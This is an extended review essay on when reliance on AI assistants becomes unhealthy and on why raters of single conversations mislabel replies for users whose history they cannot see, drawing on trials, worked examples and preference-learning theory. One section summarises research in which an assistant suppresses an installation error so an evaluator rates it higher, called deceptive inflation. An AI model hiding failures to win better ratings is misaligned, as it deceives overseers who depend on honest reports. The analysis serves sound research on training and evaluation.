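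If the service went down for a week, the student would hand in an essay late and the widower would sleep badly, but the blind woman couldn't read her post or tell two tins apart. Losing the most in an outage doesn't make her reliance the least healthy of the three. It makes more sense to compare her life now with the life she would have had without the assistant, waiting for a neighbour to read her letters, and by that comparison she functions better. Outages are still a problem, so the developer should keep the service dependable and she should have a backup. She also can't check the assistant's description of a medicine label by looking at it, so she would do well to test its accuracy now and then with a sighted friend.

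The student's case is more worrying, because her marks with the assistant may be as good as ever while her unaided work gets worse. Dagnino and colleagues report converging evidence that people who rely heavily on AI for thinking have weaker skills afterwards and perform worse when it is unavailable. They also cite a study in which students using AI tools answered more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. But most of the studies they reviewed were surveys taken at a single moment, so the explanation may be that weaker students turn to AI more. A teacher could check whether this student's own skills have declined by comparing an unaided essay from the start of the year with one from the end.

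Even a clear decline in a student's ability to organise an argument would not settle whether her reliance on an assistant is unhealthy, because that also depends on whether she needs the skill. She does, since her course is partly meant to teach it. A shop owner who has an assistant outline her weekly newsletter may lose the same skill without missing it.

The displacement standard suits the widower better. If his nightly conversation has replaced a phone call to his sister, he has lost something, but he may not have if it fills an hour of silence. The transcript could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody would have to compare how often he saw and spoke to people before and after he began using the assistant, and allow for the effect of his wife's death on his social life. Displacement is harder to judge for the blind woman, whose assistant has replaced the neighbour who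 used to read her post. She may be delighted to stop asking for favours and invite the neighbour for coffee instead, or the visits may stop.

Under the third standard, the person decides whether their reliance is healthy. The blind woman presumably endorses hers without hesitation. The student wants an outline at midnight before a deadline, but during the holidays she might say she wishes she could still start writing on her own. Because each person decides for themselves, she and the shop owner can judge the loss of the same skill differently.

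Its weakness is that people judge with limited knowledge and with preferences that using the assistant may have changed. The widower may not notice that he phones his sister less. If a year of effortless conversation has made human company seem like hard work, he may endorse an arrangement he would have refused at the start. Asking him again after a fortnight's break could help, but it would be unreasonable to ask the blind woman to take one. Some people will also disown a habit that does them good because it embarrasses them.

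The person's own considered view should still decide, since it is their life, but that view is worth much more when they know how their abilities and relationships have changed. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, and treats the bond as a concern when the person repeatedly struggles to adapt it, with real consequences for them. This suggests also asking whether the widower could skip a night when his son visits, or get used to a new model.

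### When dependence makes people more independent

Research on couples gives some reason to doubt that the more people can lean on an assistant, the less they will do for themselves. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney tested whether people become more self-sufficient when their partner accepts their dependence at times of need, for example by responding sensitively to signs of distress. Her two studies combined the couples' own reports with observation in a laboratory, and she also manipulated the help that partners gave. She found that accepting a partner's dependence promoted that partner's independence.

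Attachment theory offers an explanation. Someone who is confident that help will come doesn't have to keep checking, and can take on harder things alone. The blind woman might travel to a new city because she trusts the assistant to read the station signs.

But Feeney studied couples, and her hypothesis was about support that people need. A partner who is at work can't answer every small question, so the other person tries first. An assistant answers at once, whether or not the user needs help, so a student who gets an outline in ten seconds doesn't have to find out whether she could have written one. To give support closer to the kind Feeney studied, the assistant might first ask the student for her own three main points. To find out whether the paradox carries over to assistants, researchers would have to record what users later attempt without help.

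If it does carry over, an assistant that pushes people away whenever they rely on it could make them more dependent, which matters for any rules developers write about reliance.

### Five minutes a day for a month

The largest early trial of everyday chatbot use came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal prompts, non-personal prompts or a free choice of topic. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a different outcome in the same 981 people, so the two papers describe one trial and can't corroborate each other. The analysis leaves out more than half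 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because they skipped daily tasks or surveys.

After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more informative. At typical levels of use, people who used a voice version ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics.

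People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This result is hard to interpret because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke up in week 2, for example, might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk for hours.

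The subject of a conversation may not reveal whether someone is becoming dependent. Longer use was associated with a steeper rise in emotional dependence among people given non-personal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, than among those who chose their own topics.

Shi and colleagues asked these people whether they would choose to talk to AI about a personal issue and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so people could choose both. Over the month, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift was largest among people with personal prompts, where the share for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% and the share for humans fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. With non-personal prompts, neither share changed much. The groups already differed by 11 points in their preference for AI before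 the trial began, but the shift remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

A shift of this sort might be justified trust rather than unhealthy reliance. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who got the AI rated its emotional support higher afterwards than they had expected to. About 70% of them said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who got a human, and the difference appeared whether people had originally asked for an AI or a human. It's reasonable for people to want something again when it works better than they expected. It would be a problem if they stopped talking to friends, but Shi and colleagues measured people's stated preferences, not whom they actually turned to.

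They also found that, in the month-long trial, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed empathy were more likely to prefer AI at the end and less likely to prefer a human. This is only a correlation, since people who share more problems get more sympathy. But a rater who read one of those replies would probably have given it a higher score for warmth, and could not have known whether the user later changed whom they confided in.

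### Liking it less and wanting it more

To examine the appeal of that warmth, Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants discussed either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

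In the first session, people found the friendly, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never rated the friendly versions significantly more helpful. Over the weeks, participants felt less understood and became sadder at the thought of conversations ending. This sadness increased faster with the friendly versions. Participants with friendly versions also scored about 6 points higher on interest in future AI companionship.

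Kirk and colleagues compare this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. People can keep wanting an experience that they enjoy less and less. In the study, 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, though some will fall into this group through ordinary fluctuations in their answers. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

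A month of friendly conversation with an AI produced no detectable benefit to mental or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparing both groups with people in a separate study who talked to the AI only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and the political ones did some good, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

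The sadness may mean less than it seems to, because most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when something they do every day ends. When the researchers gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the AI, 44% took it, possibly out of affection or just politeness. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, so politeness is probably not the whole explanation.

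The shrinking gap is the important result for training, because a rater who compares two replies is in roughly the position of a participant on the first day, when friendliness had its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers use for training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

### Two weeks without AI

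Researchers can study what happens when people who already use AI every day stop, though it is too late to observe them starting. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected any ChatGPT messages that participants sent from other devices.

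Loneliness fell further in the fourteen-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but did not report better moods or greater general well-being.

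Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of these participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When Zhao and colleagues asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, about 8% described asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking family members for recipes. If that explains even part of the effect, a rater who reads the conversations can't detect it. The rater would see a user ask for a lentil soup recipe and get a good one, but not that the user would otherwise have called a parent.

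The effect is small and the trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for a fortnight may expect to feel more sociable. The fourteen-day group could earn a bonus of $80 for complying, compared with under $6 for the others. That probably helps explain why only 14% of the fourteen-day group dropped out before the intervention ended, compared with 26% of the one-day group. About a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days had used AI at some point when they shouldn't have. Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered analysis, though they report that one closer to the original plan gave similar estimates. Only 442 people answered the final survey.

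The recruitment is a more serious problem for studying reliant users. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial measured how AI affects the social lives of people who can easily do without it. The blind woman would surely have refused, and perhaps the widower would have too.

Among those people, loneliness fell further for those with older ChatGPT accounts, while the minutes they spent with AI each day made no difference to the effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. A developer that looked only for heavy daily use would miss this difference.

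The results are also weak evidence against the dependency paradox. If a dependable assistant made people more self-sufficient, taking it away should have made them feel less capable, but two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group. The evidence is weak because this difference had not appeared when the fourteen days ended, and people may have felt competent because they had completed a difficult challenge.

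The closest evidence for someone like the widower comes from *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, long enough for habits and friendships to change. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use the service, so people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep using it.

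### The case against "attachment" and "addiction"

These findings don't establish that people form true attachments to assistants or become addicted to them, and the evidence for those labels is much thinner than their popularity suggests. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers on trust, reliance, attachment and dependence and argued that these labels describe different processes. Only 22 were original empirical studies, and Yan judged the evidence to be weaker in 16 of them and moderate in six. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have selected different papers. But Dagnino and colleagues also found that the field consists mostly of one-off surveys, more than half of them of students, and a one-off survey can't show that someone has tried for months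 to stop and failed.

Researchers disagree about what should count as attachment to an AI. De Freitas argues, according to a summary by the HBS AI Institute, that attachment theory already explains people's bonds with AI companions. *Human-AI attachment* describes other scholars who think research has drifted from the classic definition and should return to it. The trials support part of that definition. Kirk and colleagues found sadness at separation and a wish for more AI company, but they did not test whether the AI served as a secure base. Four weeks with an experimental chatbot is also a short time to form a bond like the one with a parent.

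People's distress when a company changes or removes their AI companion does not by itself show that their reliance was unhealthy, since people can also grieve for a routine or a place. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of such cases, cautions that the evidence links the disruption, users' existing vulnerabilities and their distress but does not establish causation.

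The case for addiction is weaker still. Critics point to a lack of evidence that chatbot users suffer serious consequences or stop functioning. Kirk and colleagues' results only partly fit the pattern of addiction. With drugs and gambling, a larger dose usually brings more dependence, but participants liked the most relationship-seeking version less than the moderate one and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues think displacement may be a better description, meaning that conversations take up time people could have spent on something more beneficial. They add that some vulnerable users seem to come to serious harm. A month-long trial of the general public, with researchers monitoring everyone's welfare, was unlikely to detect that.

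The wrong label can do harm in either direction. If the widower's daughter decides that he is an addict, she may talk him out of the one conversation he can count on each day. If the student hears that AI addiction is a myth, she may conclude that she has nothing to worry about, even though she doesn't have to be addicted to lose the ability to start an essay.

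## The argument from missing history

The widower's late-night conversation could read the same whether it had replaced a phone call to his sister or an hour of silence. His case is one instance of a general argument that ratings of single conversations must get some labels wrong, however careful and expert the raters are. A label here is whatever the rater records about the replies, such as which of two is better. The argument goes like this:

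1. A label can depend only on what the rater sees, along with what the rater already knows or assumes.
2. Users with different histories can produce exactly the same text.
3. The better reply can differ between those users.
4. So a rater who sees only the text cannot label the replies correctly for both users.

When two users have identical transcripts, a rater who sees only the transcript gives both the same label. If the right labels differ, that label is wrong for at least one of the users. Hiring more raters, or more skilled ones, doesn't help. If 60% of them prefer reply A, then 60% are right about the user who needs A and 40% are right about the user who needs B. The two figures always add up to 100%, so raters can't become more accurate about one user without becoming less accurate about the other.

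Probably nobody disputes that a label depends only on what the rater sees and assumes. The claims about users hold in some conversations but not in others. For example, two people who ask for the boiling point of water have different histories but need the same answer. So the argument proves that some labels are wrong wherever premises 2 and 3 both hold, but not how often that happens or how much it matters.

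### Ten mentions of distress

Suppose a user mentions signs of mental distress ten times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if all ten mentions come in a single conversation, the user may just be curious or exploring the subject. One mention in each of ten weekly sessions may point to a more dangerous psychological pattern. The amount of text is similar, but the weekly mentions span more than two months.

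A rater who sees one session from each user could easily rank the two cases the wrong way round. The first user's transcript contains ten references to distress and looks alarming, while any one of the second user's transcripts contains a single reference and looks like a bad day. In week 1, the second user may need only a kind reply and a question. By week 10, the assistant should probably mention that the distress has come up every week and ask whether the user has talked to anyone else about it. A rater who sees only week 10 cannot check whether it has come up every week, and may well prefer the kind reply.

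Mitchell and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and don't estimate how often either reading would be right. Ten mentions in an hour could also come from someone in an acute crisis. But the case shows that the missing information can be as small as a set of dates. If someone pasted the ten weekly sessions together without dates, a rater could read every word and still mistake them for one long conversation.

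### An ambiguous text message

An invented example shows how much a missing history can matter. A user pastes in a text from a friend, "ok, see you whenever", and asks the assistant to say it's fine. One reply gives that reassurance. Another says that nobody could tell whether it's fine from four words, and that if the user often needs someone to check messages like this, the checking may be prolonging the worry.

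Reassurance is worth +1 to a user who asks occasionally, and the reply that names the pattern is worth 0. To a user who asks every day, reassurance is worth −3, because it makes tomorrow's question more likely, and naming the pattern is worth +2. If p is the share of conversations that come from daily askers, the average values are:

Always reassure: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3) = 1 − 4p

Always name the pattern: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 2 = 2p

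Choose according to the user's history: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 2 = 1 + p

| Share of conversations from daily askers | Always reassure | Always name the pattern | Choose by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| One sixth | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

At 10%, reassurance is the better single policy, so a rater who has to give one label for everybody should choose it. Above one sixth, it is the worse policy. Seeing the history would add 0.5 per conversation at 10% and 0.6 at 40%. It would add the most, 0.83, at the break-even point of one sixth, where both fixed policies do equally badly.

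These averages assume that someone weighs the two kinds of user correctly. Each rater probably imagines one user instead and picks the reply that suits that person. Even if the raters imagine users in exactly the right proportions, 60% of them still choose reassurance when daily askers account for 40% of conversations. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60–40 split into a higher score for reassurance, and the assistant learns to reassure everyone, at an average value of −0.6 instead of 0.8. The choice makes a difference of only 1 unit to an occasional user and 5 to a daily asker, but each vote counts the same. Reassurance wins the vote as long as daily askers account for less than half of all conversations.

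Graded ratings could fix some of this. Suppose raters who imagine an occasional user mark reassurance "slightly better", raters who imagine a daily asker mark naming the pattern "much better", and the reward model gives the second judgement three times the weight. If 40% of raters imagine a daily asker, naming the pattern would win by 1.2 to 0.6. But nothing in the user's message suggests a daily habit, so most raters will probably imagine an occasional user, and a finer scale would have little disagreement to record.

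### Why conversations matter more than users

Because p is a share of conversations, it can reach 40% even when few users are anxious. If one of 46 users asks every day for a 30-day month and the other 45 ask once each, the daily asker accounts for 30 of the 75 conversations, or 40%, but only about 2% of the users. One daily asker among 151 users is enough for p to reach the break-even point of one sixth.

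The assistant does good or harm each time it replies, so its effects add up over conversations. The example counts one person thirty times because she asks thirty times and the −3 is what she loses each time. Counting her once would leave out most of her loss. The example simplifies by treating these losses as equal, since the first reassurance probably did her no harm and the thirtieth might do more harm than the tenth.

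A developer can get this share badly wrong when building a dataset. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 cases from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. The benchmark limits how often the same user can appear, which is sensible if the aim is to represent many kinds of people. But if a developer took just one conversation from each of the 46 users, daily askers would make up 2% of the data, and reassurance would appear better, by 0.91 to 0.04.

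### When the reward model lacks the context

The trouble with votes is an example of a more general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects which reply people choose but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

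Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the other candidates. With only two replies, this amounts to a majority vote. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of replies, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. Real training falls short of all three, but having fewer votes wouldn't add information about what is at stake.

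Ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average value when, roughly, hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to the value of every reply. A rater's lapses of attention might add noise like that, but a user's history doesn't. In the example, reassurance is worth 4 less to a daily asker than to an occasional user, while the other reply is worth 2 more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank replies by their average value, even with unlimited data. Suppose that daily askers cared much less, so that reassurance was worth 0 to them instead of −3 and naming the pattern was worth 0.5 instead of 2. With 40% daily askers, raters would still split 60–40, but reassurance would now be the better policy, with an average value of 0.6 against 0.2. The two situations produce identical comparisons but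 have opposite best policies.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that produce a range of possible scores for each reply. They tested them on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which ratings were which. In one version, the text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on each kind of rating separately, but only 53% when they mixed them. They could tell from the drop that something was missing. A developer could also train an assistant to avoid replies whose lowest plausible score is very bad, which might make it more cautious about offering reassurance. But this method detects hidden context through disagreement, so if every rater imagines an occasional user, the ratings will agree and the method will not detect that context is missing.

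### When the rater lacks it too

The customers in the Pell Grant example know their own finances, but that information doesn't reach the reward model. A rater who reads a stranger's conversation never had the information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators in that position. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error message when an installation fails. Unless the evaluator is suspicious enough, they rate the log without errors above one that shows the failure.

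Their model has a single evaluator with fixed values, who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and picks whichever option seems better, with some random error. Training treats these picks as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, training then favours whatever behaviour looks best to the evaluator. If that behaviour isn't the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the results by more than they would with the best behaviour, and the assistant scores higher overall. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the results by less than they would with the best behaviour, but the results are worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work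 in detail, leaving no time to discuss next steps.

These definitions fit the ambiguous text message. Suppose the assistant remembers each user perfectly, while the rater sees only the message and assumes that everyone asks occasionally. If the assistant reassures a daily asker, the rater scores the reply +1, but its true value is −3. If it points out the pattern to her, the rater scores the reply 0, but its true value is +2. With 10% daily askers, an assistant that reassures everyone gets an average score of 1.0, and one that chooses correctly for each user gets 0.9. Their true averages are 0.6 and 1.1. This counts as deceptive inflation even though nobody intended to deceive anyone. Better memory alone wouldn't help the daily asker, because training would teach the assistant to ignore what it remembered.

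A developer could try to correct for this by working out what raters believe about the users they can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations and found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of the three to luck. They also prove that some ambiguity can remain even when the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, because the evaluator's choices reveal only an average over the situations the evaluator considers possible. If raters believe that 10% of conversations come from daily askers and prefer reassurance by 0.4 on average, the values in the example could be correct, but reassurance could also be better by 0.4 for every user, daily or occasional. More ratings of the same message wouldn't show which is true.

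Lang and colleagues mention one exception, which they call unrealistic. An evaluator who knew precisely how the assistant behaves in every situation, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, could give correct feedback without observing anything. But that evaluator would be assessing the assistant's behaviour towards all its users rather than choosing between two replies.

These results mean that showing raters the history would fix only part of the problem. Suppose 40% of conversations come from daily askers, and raters who see the history label every conversation correctly. If the reward model still receives only the transcript, 60% of its examples favour reassurance, so it still learns to score reassurance higher for everyone. To get the full benefit of choosing by history, the developer has to give that history to the rater, the reward model and the assistant.

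### The same reply, scored twice

Researchers can estimate how often a missing history matters by scoring the same reply with and without information about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe for Whom?* for advice on health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, the most vulnerable of whom had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7.

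When the judge had no client profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). The same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the judge saw the profile of a highly vulnerable client. For the least vulnerable clients, the scores stayed level or rose slightly, so the judge without a profile seems to have scored the answers as if they were for someone fairly robust.

Kempermann and colleagues used invented clients and did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied real users, collecting the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 health conversations from 427 of them, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the replies first with only the last few turns of the conversation for context,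 and then again with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. Only 6% to 10% of those that looked high-risk became low-risk, depending on the country. Fitness advice changed most. Without profiles, 28% to 38% of those conversations were high-risk, compared with 55% to 68% with them. Fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer or an operation months ago.

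These are a language model's estimates of risk, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not observe whether anyone came to harm. The conversations with a usable profile were riskier than average to begin with. The model may also become stricter about everything after reading a list of someone's illnesses.

Hong and colleagues tested for a similar effect in a different setting, comparing replies that an assistant wrote with and without a profile of the user. A judge with no profile preferred the reply written without one 62.5% of the time, which fell to 54.8% when the judge saw the profile. Scrambling the profile removed only 57% of that shift, so a fair part of the change came from the judge having any profile at all, true or false. If the same thing happened with the health conversations, a quarter overestimates the share of verdicts that should change. A much smaller share would still matter,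 because the people affected are disproportionately ill.

### When the transcript gives the history away

Someone who thinks ratings work well enough could reply that different users rarely produce identical transcripts, since people reveal a lot about themselves as they write. Someone who asks every day, for example, might add "sorry, me again". Hong and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. They collected 800 pairs of replies and inferred which reply the user preferred, either from the user's own choice or, when the user had asked for a new answer, by assuming the new one was better. Ten annotators who saw the conversations but knew nothing else about the users matched those preferences about 83% of the time. They did just as well on the 200 pairs in which the better reply respected a long-term preference.

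So a stranger can often tell what a user will like, at least for pairs that had passed a human check, which may have removed some of the puzzling ones. That doesn't mean the stranger can tell what the user needs. A user who asks every day wants reassurance and would choose it, but a rater who predicts that choice perfectly still gives the wrong label, because she needs something else.

Transcripts from reliant users may also be the least informative, because people leave out what they think the listener already knows, as Marta did in week 4. As assistants remember more, users have less reason to repeat themselves, and their messages become harder for an outsider to interpret.

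Even users who explain their circumstances may not explain enough. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They used either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that users of language models said they would most likely mention. For highly vulnerable clients, the safety score rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but the judge with the full profile still scored the answers about a point lower than the judge without it. The choice between the two sets of facts made little difference, since the two lists of five were nearly the same.

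Part of that remaining gap may be due to the models that wrote the answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in most of the high-risk cases they examined, the user had already disclosed the crucial fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT used it to adjust the tone and content of the reply but didn't add a warning or suggest a doctor. A rater can catch that mistake only if the fact appears in the transcript being rated.

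### Asking the user

The assistant could perhaps avoid choosing between two imperfect replies by asking, "Do you often find yourself checking messages like this?" It could then reassure an occasional user and point out the pattern to someone who asks every day. If one question suits both users, premise 3 fails, and a rater could correctly prefer the question without knowing which kind of user had asked.

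This is the best of the objections because it needs no new data about anyone. In the 10% case, a truthful answer would raise the average value from 0.6 to 1.1, so the question is worth asking if the user's time and irritation reduce that value by less than 0.5. But if half of the daily askers say no, out of embarrassment or because they haven't noticed the habit, the average rises only to 0.85, and the reduction has to be less than 0.25. Someone who badly wants reassurance also has a reason to give whichever answer will get it.

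Asking the user works less well for needs that develop slowly. The second user in Mitchell and colleagues' case may not know that she has mentioned her low mood in every session for ten weeks, and the student may sincerely believe that her essays are as good as ever. If the assistant has memory, users can also reasonably object to explaining something again, so the question a rater likes best may be one the user has already answered. The rater can't tell without seeing the earlier conversations.

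### Giving raters a summary

The most direct solution is to show raters the missing information. Some experiments suggest that this is practical and changes the results. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) studied requests that leave out who is asking and why. It gave evaluators invented follow-up questions and answers that supplied this context, and agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. The added context sometimes changed which of two models came out ahead.

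Human annotators can also work from profiles based on real conversations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators first compared users' conversation histories with lists of attributes extracted from them, and marked whether each attribute made sense. Annotators later saw a user's profile, a prompt and two replies, and rated which reply was better in light of each relevant attribute. They produced 367 ratings for 80 items. But rating one attribute at a time can miss problems that arise only when attributes combine, as Marta's medicine and interview date did.

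How much a profile helps raters also depends on what it contains. Hong and colleagues used profiles that covered age, region, schooling, stage of life, type of device, how much the person used AI and how freely they gave feedback. These profiles made all 19 of the AI judges they tested better at picking the reply in the user's preferred style, by 10.7 percentage points on average. When the right choice depended on the user's underlying need, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and when it depended on long-term preferences, accuracy rose by only 1.7. Knowing that someone is a well-educated adult in a big city helps a rater judge how long and how technical a reply should be, but not whether she has asked the same question every day this month.

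Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's profiles come closer to a history, because they record illnesses, habits and circumstances that the user revealed in earlier conversations. But by design they keep lasting traits and drop one-off events and plans, which would remove Marta's interview and the assistant's offer to go through her results. The method also extracts traits from one conversation at a time and then merges duplicates, so ten weekly mentions of low mood could produce the same single entry as one mention.

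Even a careful summary leaves out information in the full record. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that examples of a person's earlier judgements worked better than a written summary of their values for predicting how harmful that person would judge a prompt to be. Harm ratings are very different from a history of conversations, but a rater who reads "values independence" in a profile has the same difficulty working out what the person it describes would want in a particular case.

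A developer could easily fix some of these omissions. Software could count the days and add a line such as "has asked about ambiguous messages on 26 of the last 30 days", which would solve the text-message example. But the developer would first have to know that frequency matters for this kind of request, and other kinds will need different counts. Raters could instead read the whole history, but for someone who talks to an assistant every day, that could take hours for a single label.

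Privacy also limits how much of a user's history raters can see. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that profiles used to protect people could also be used to surveil them, and suggest that profiles might stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. It's hard to see how a paid rater could view a profile that stays on the user's device. Users who agreed to share their histories would probably differ from those who refused, since people with the most sensitive histories have the strongest reasons to refuse.

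Even with a perfect summary, a rater would be judging a reply that affects someone else, which is a separate problem from missing history. A summary also cannot include what the assistant never learned. The widower's profile might mention his wife's death and his sister's name, but it would not show that he had stopped phoning his sister unless he had noticed this himself and told the assistant.

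## What a personal stake adds to a judgement, and what it does not

A rater who had read all six weeks of Marta's job search would know to avoid Mondays, but Marta is the one who has to sit through the interview. That stake probably makes her a better judge of the advice than any stranger, however well informed, when it comes to some needs, though for others having something to lose makes it harder to judge a reply well.

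An outside rater lacks three things that are easy to confuse. The rater doesn't know the user, doesn't bear the consequences of the reply, and judges it before anyone can see what came of it. Other judges lack only some of these:

| Judge of the advice in week 4 | Knows Marta's history | Bears the consequences | Knows how the interview went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with one transcript | No | No | No |
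| Rater with all the earlier sessions | Mostly | No | No |
| Marta, that evening | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marta, a fortnight later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Career adviser who reads everything a fortnight later | Mostly | No | If Marta reports it |

If the app had asked Marta to rate the advice that evening, she would probably have approved of it. She had a great deal at stake and knew about her Mondays, but she assumed the assistant had allowed for them. A fortnight later, after the interview, she would have rated the same advice much lower, even though she had learned nothing new about her illness and had no more at stake than before.

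To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving the history to some outside raters but not others. The studies that compare users with outsiders don't do this, so their results combine the effects of several factors.

### Users and outsiders rate the same conversations

Search researchers studied this question before chatbots were good enough to take part. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) had 25 people act as a search assistant for 51 users, who brought their own questions. The users rated each turn and each whole conversation. Outside annotators then rated the same material, and discussed and revised their ratings to reach a consensus. Their ratings partly agreed with the users' but also differed considerably. Annotators can correct one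 another's mistakes through discussion, but they can't learn from it what the user had hoped to find.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) made a similar comparison for social chatbots in *Online vs Offline*. They took 1,920 short conversations from an earlier experiment, in which people had chatted with four chatbots and rated them for qualities such as empathy and politeness. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about each conversation. The outsiders' scores correlated only weakly with the chatters' own, at 0.32. The outsiders could tell that one chatbot differed from the rest, but they missed finer differences, including the effect of whether the topic was happy or sad.

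The chatbots in this study are now obsolete, but its design is still useful because it rules out a personal stake as an explanation for the gap. The experiment gave each chatter an emotion and a situation to act out, so nothing in their lives depended on the replies, and they had no real history that an outsider could be missing. They did know what they had meant by each message, which may account for some of the gap.

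Much of the rest looks like noise. The outsiders barely agreed with one another: on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.11 for the overall rating and 0.05 for politeness. If 0.11 is roughly the reliability of one outsider's rating, averaging three of them gives:

reliability of the average = 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27

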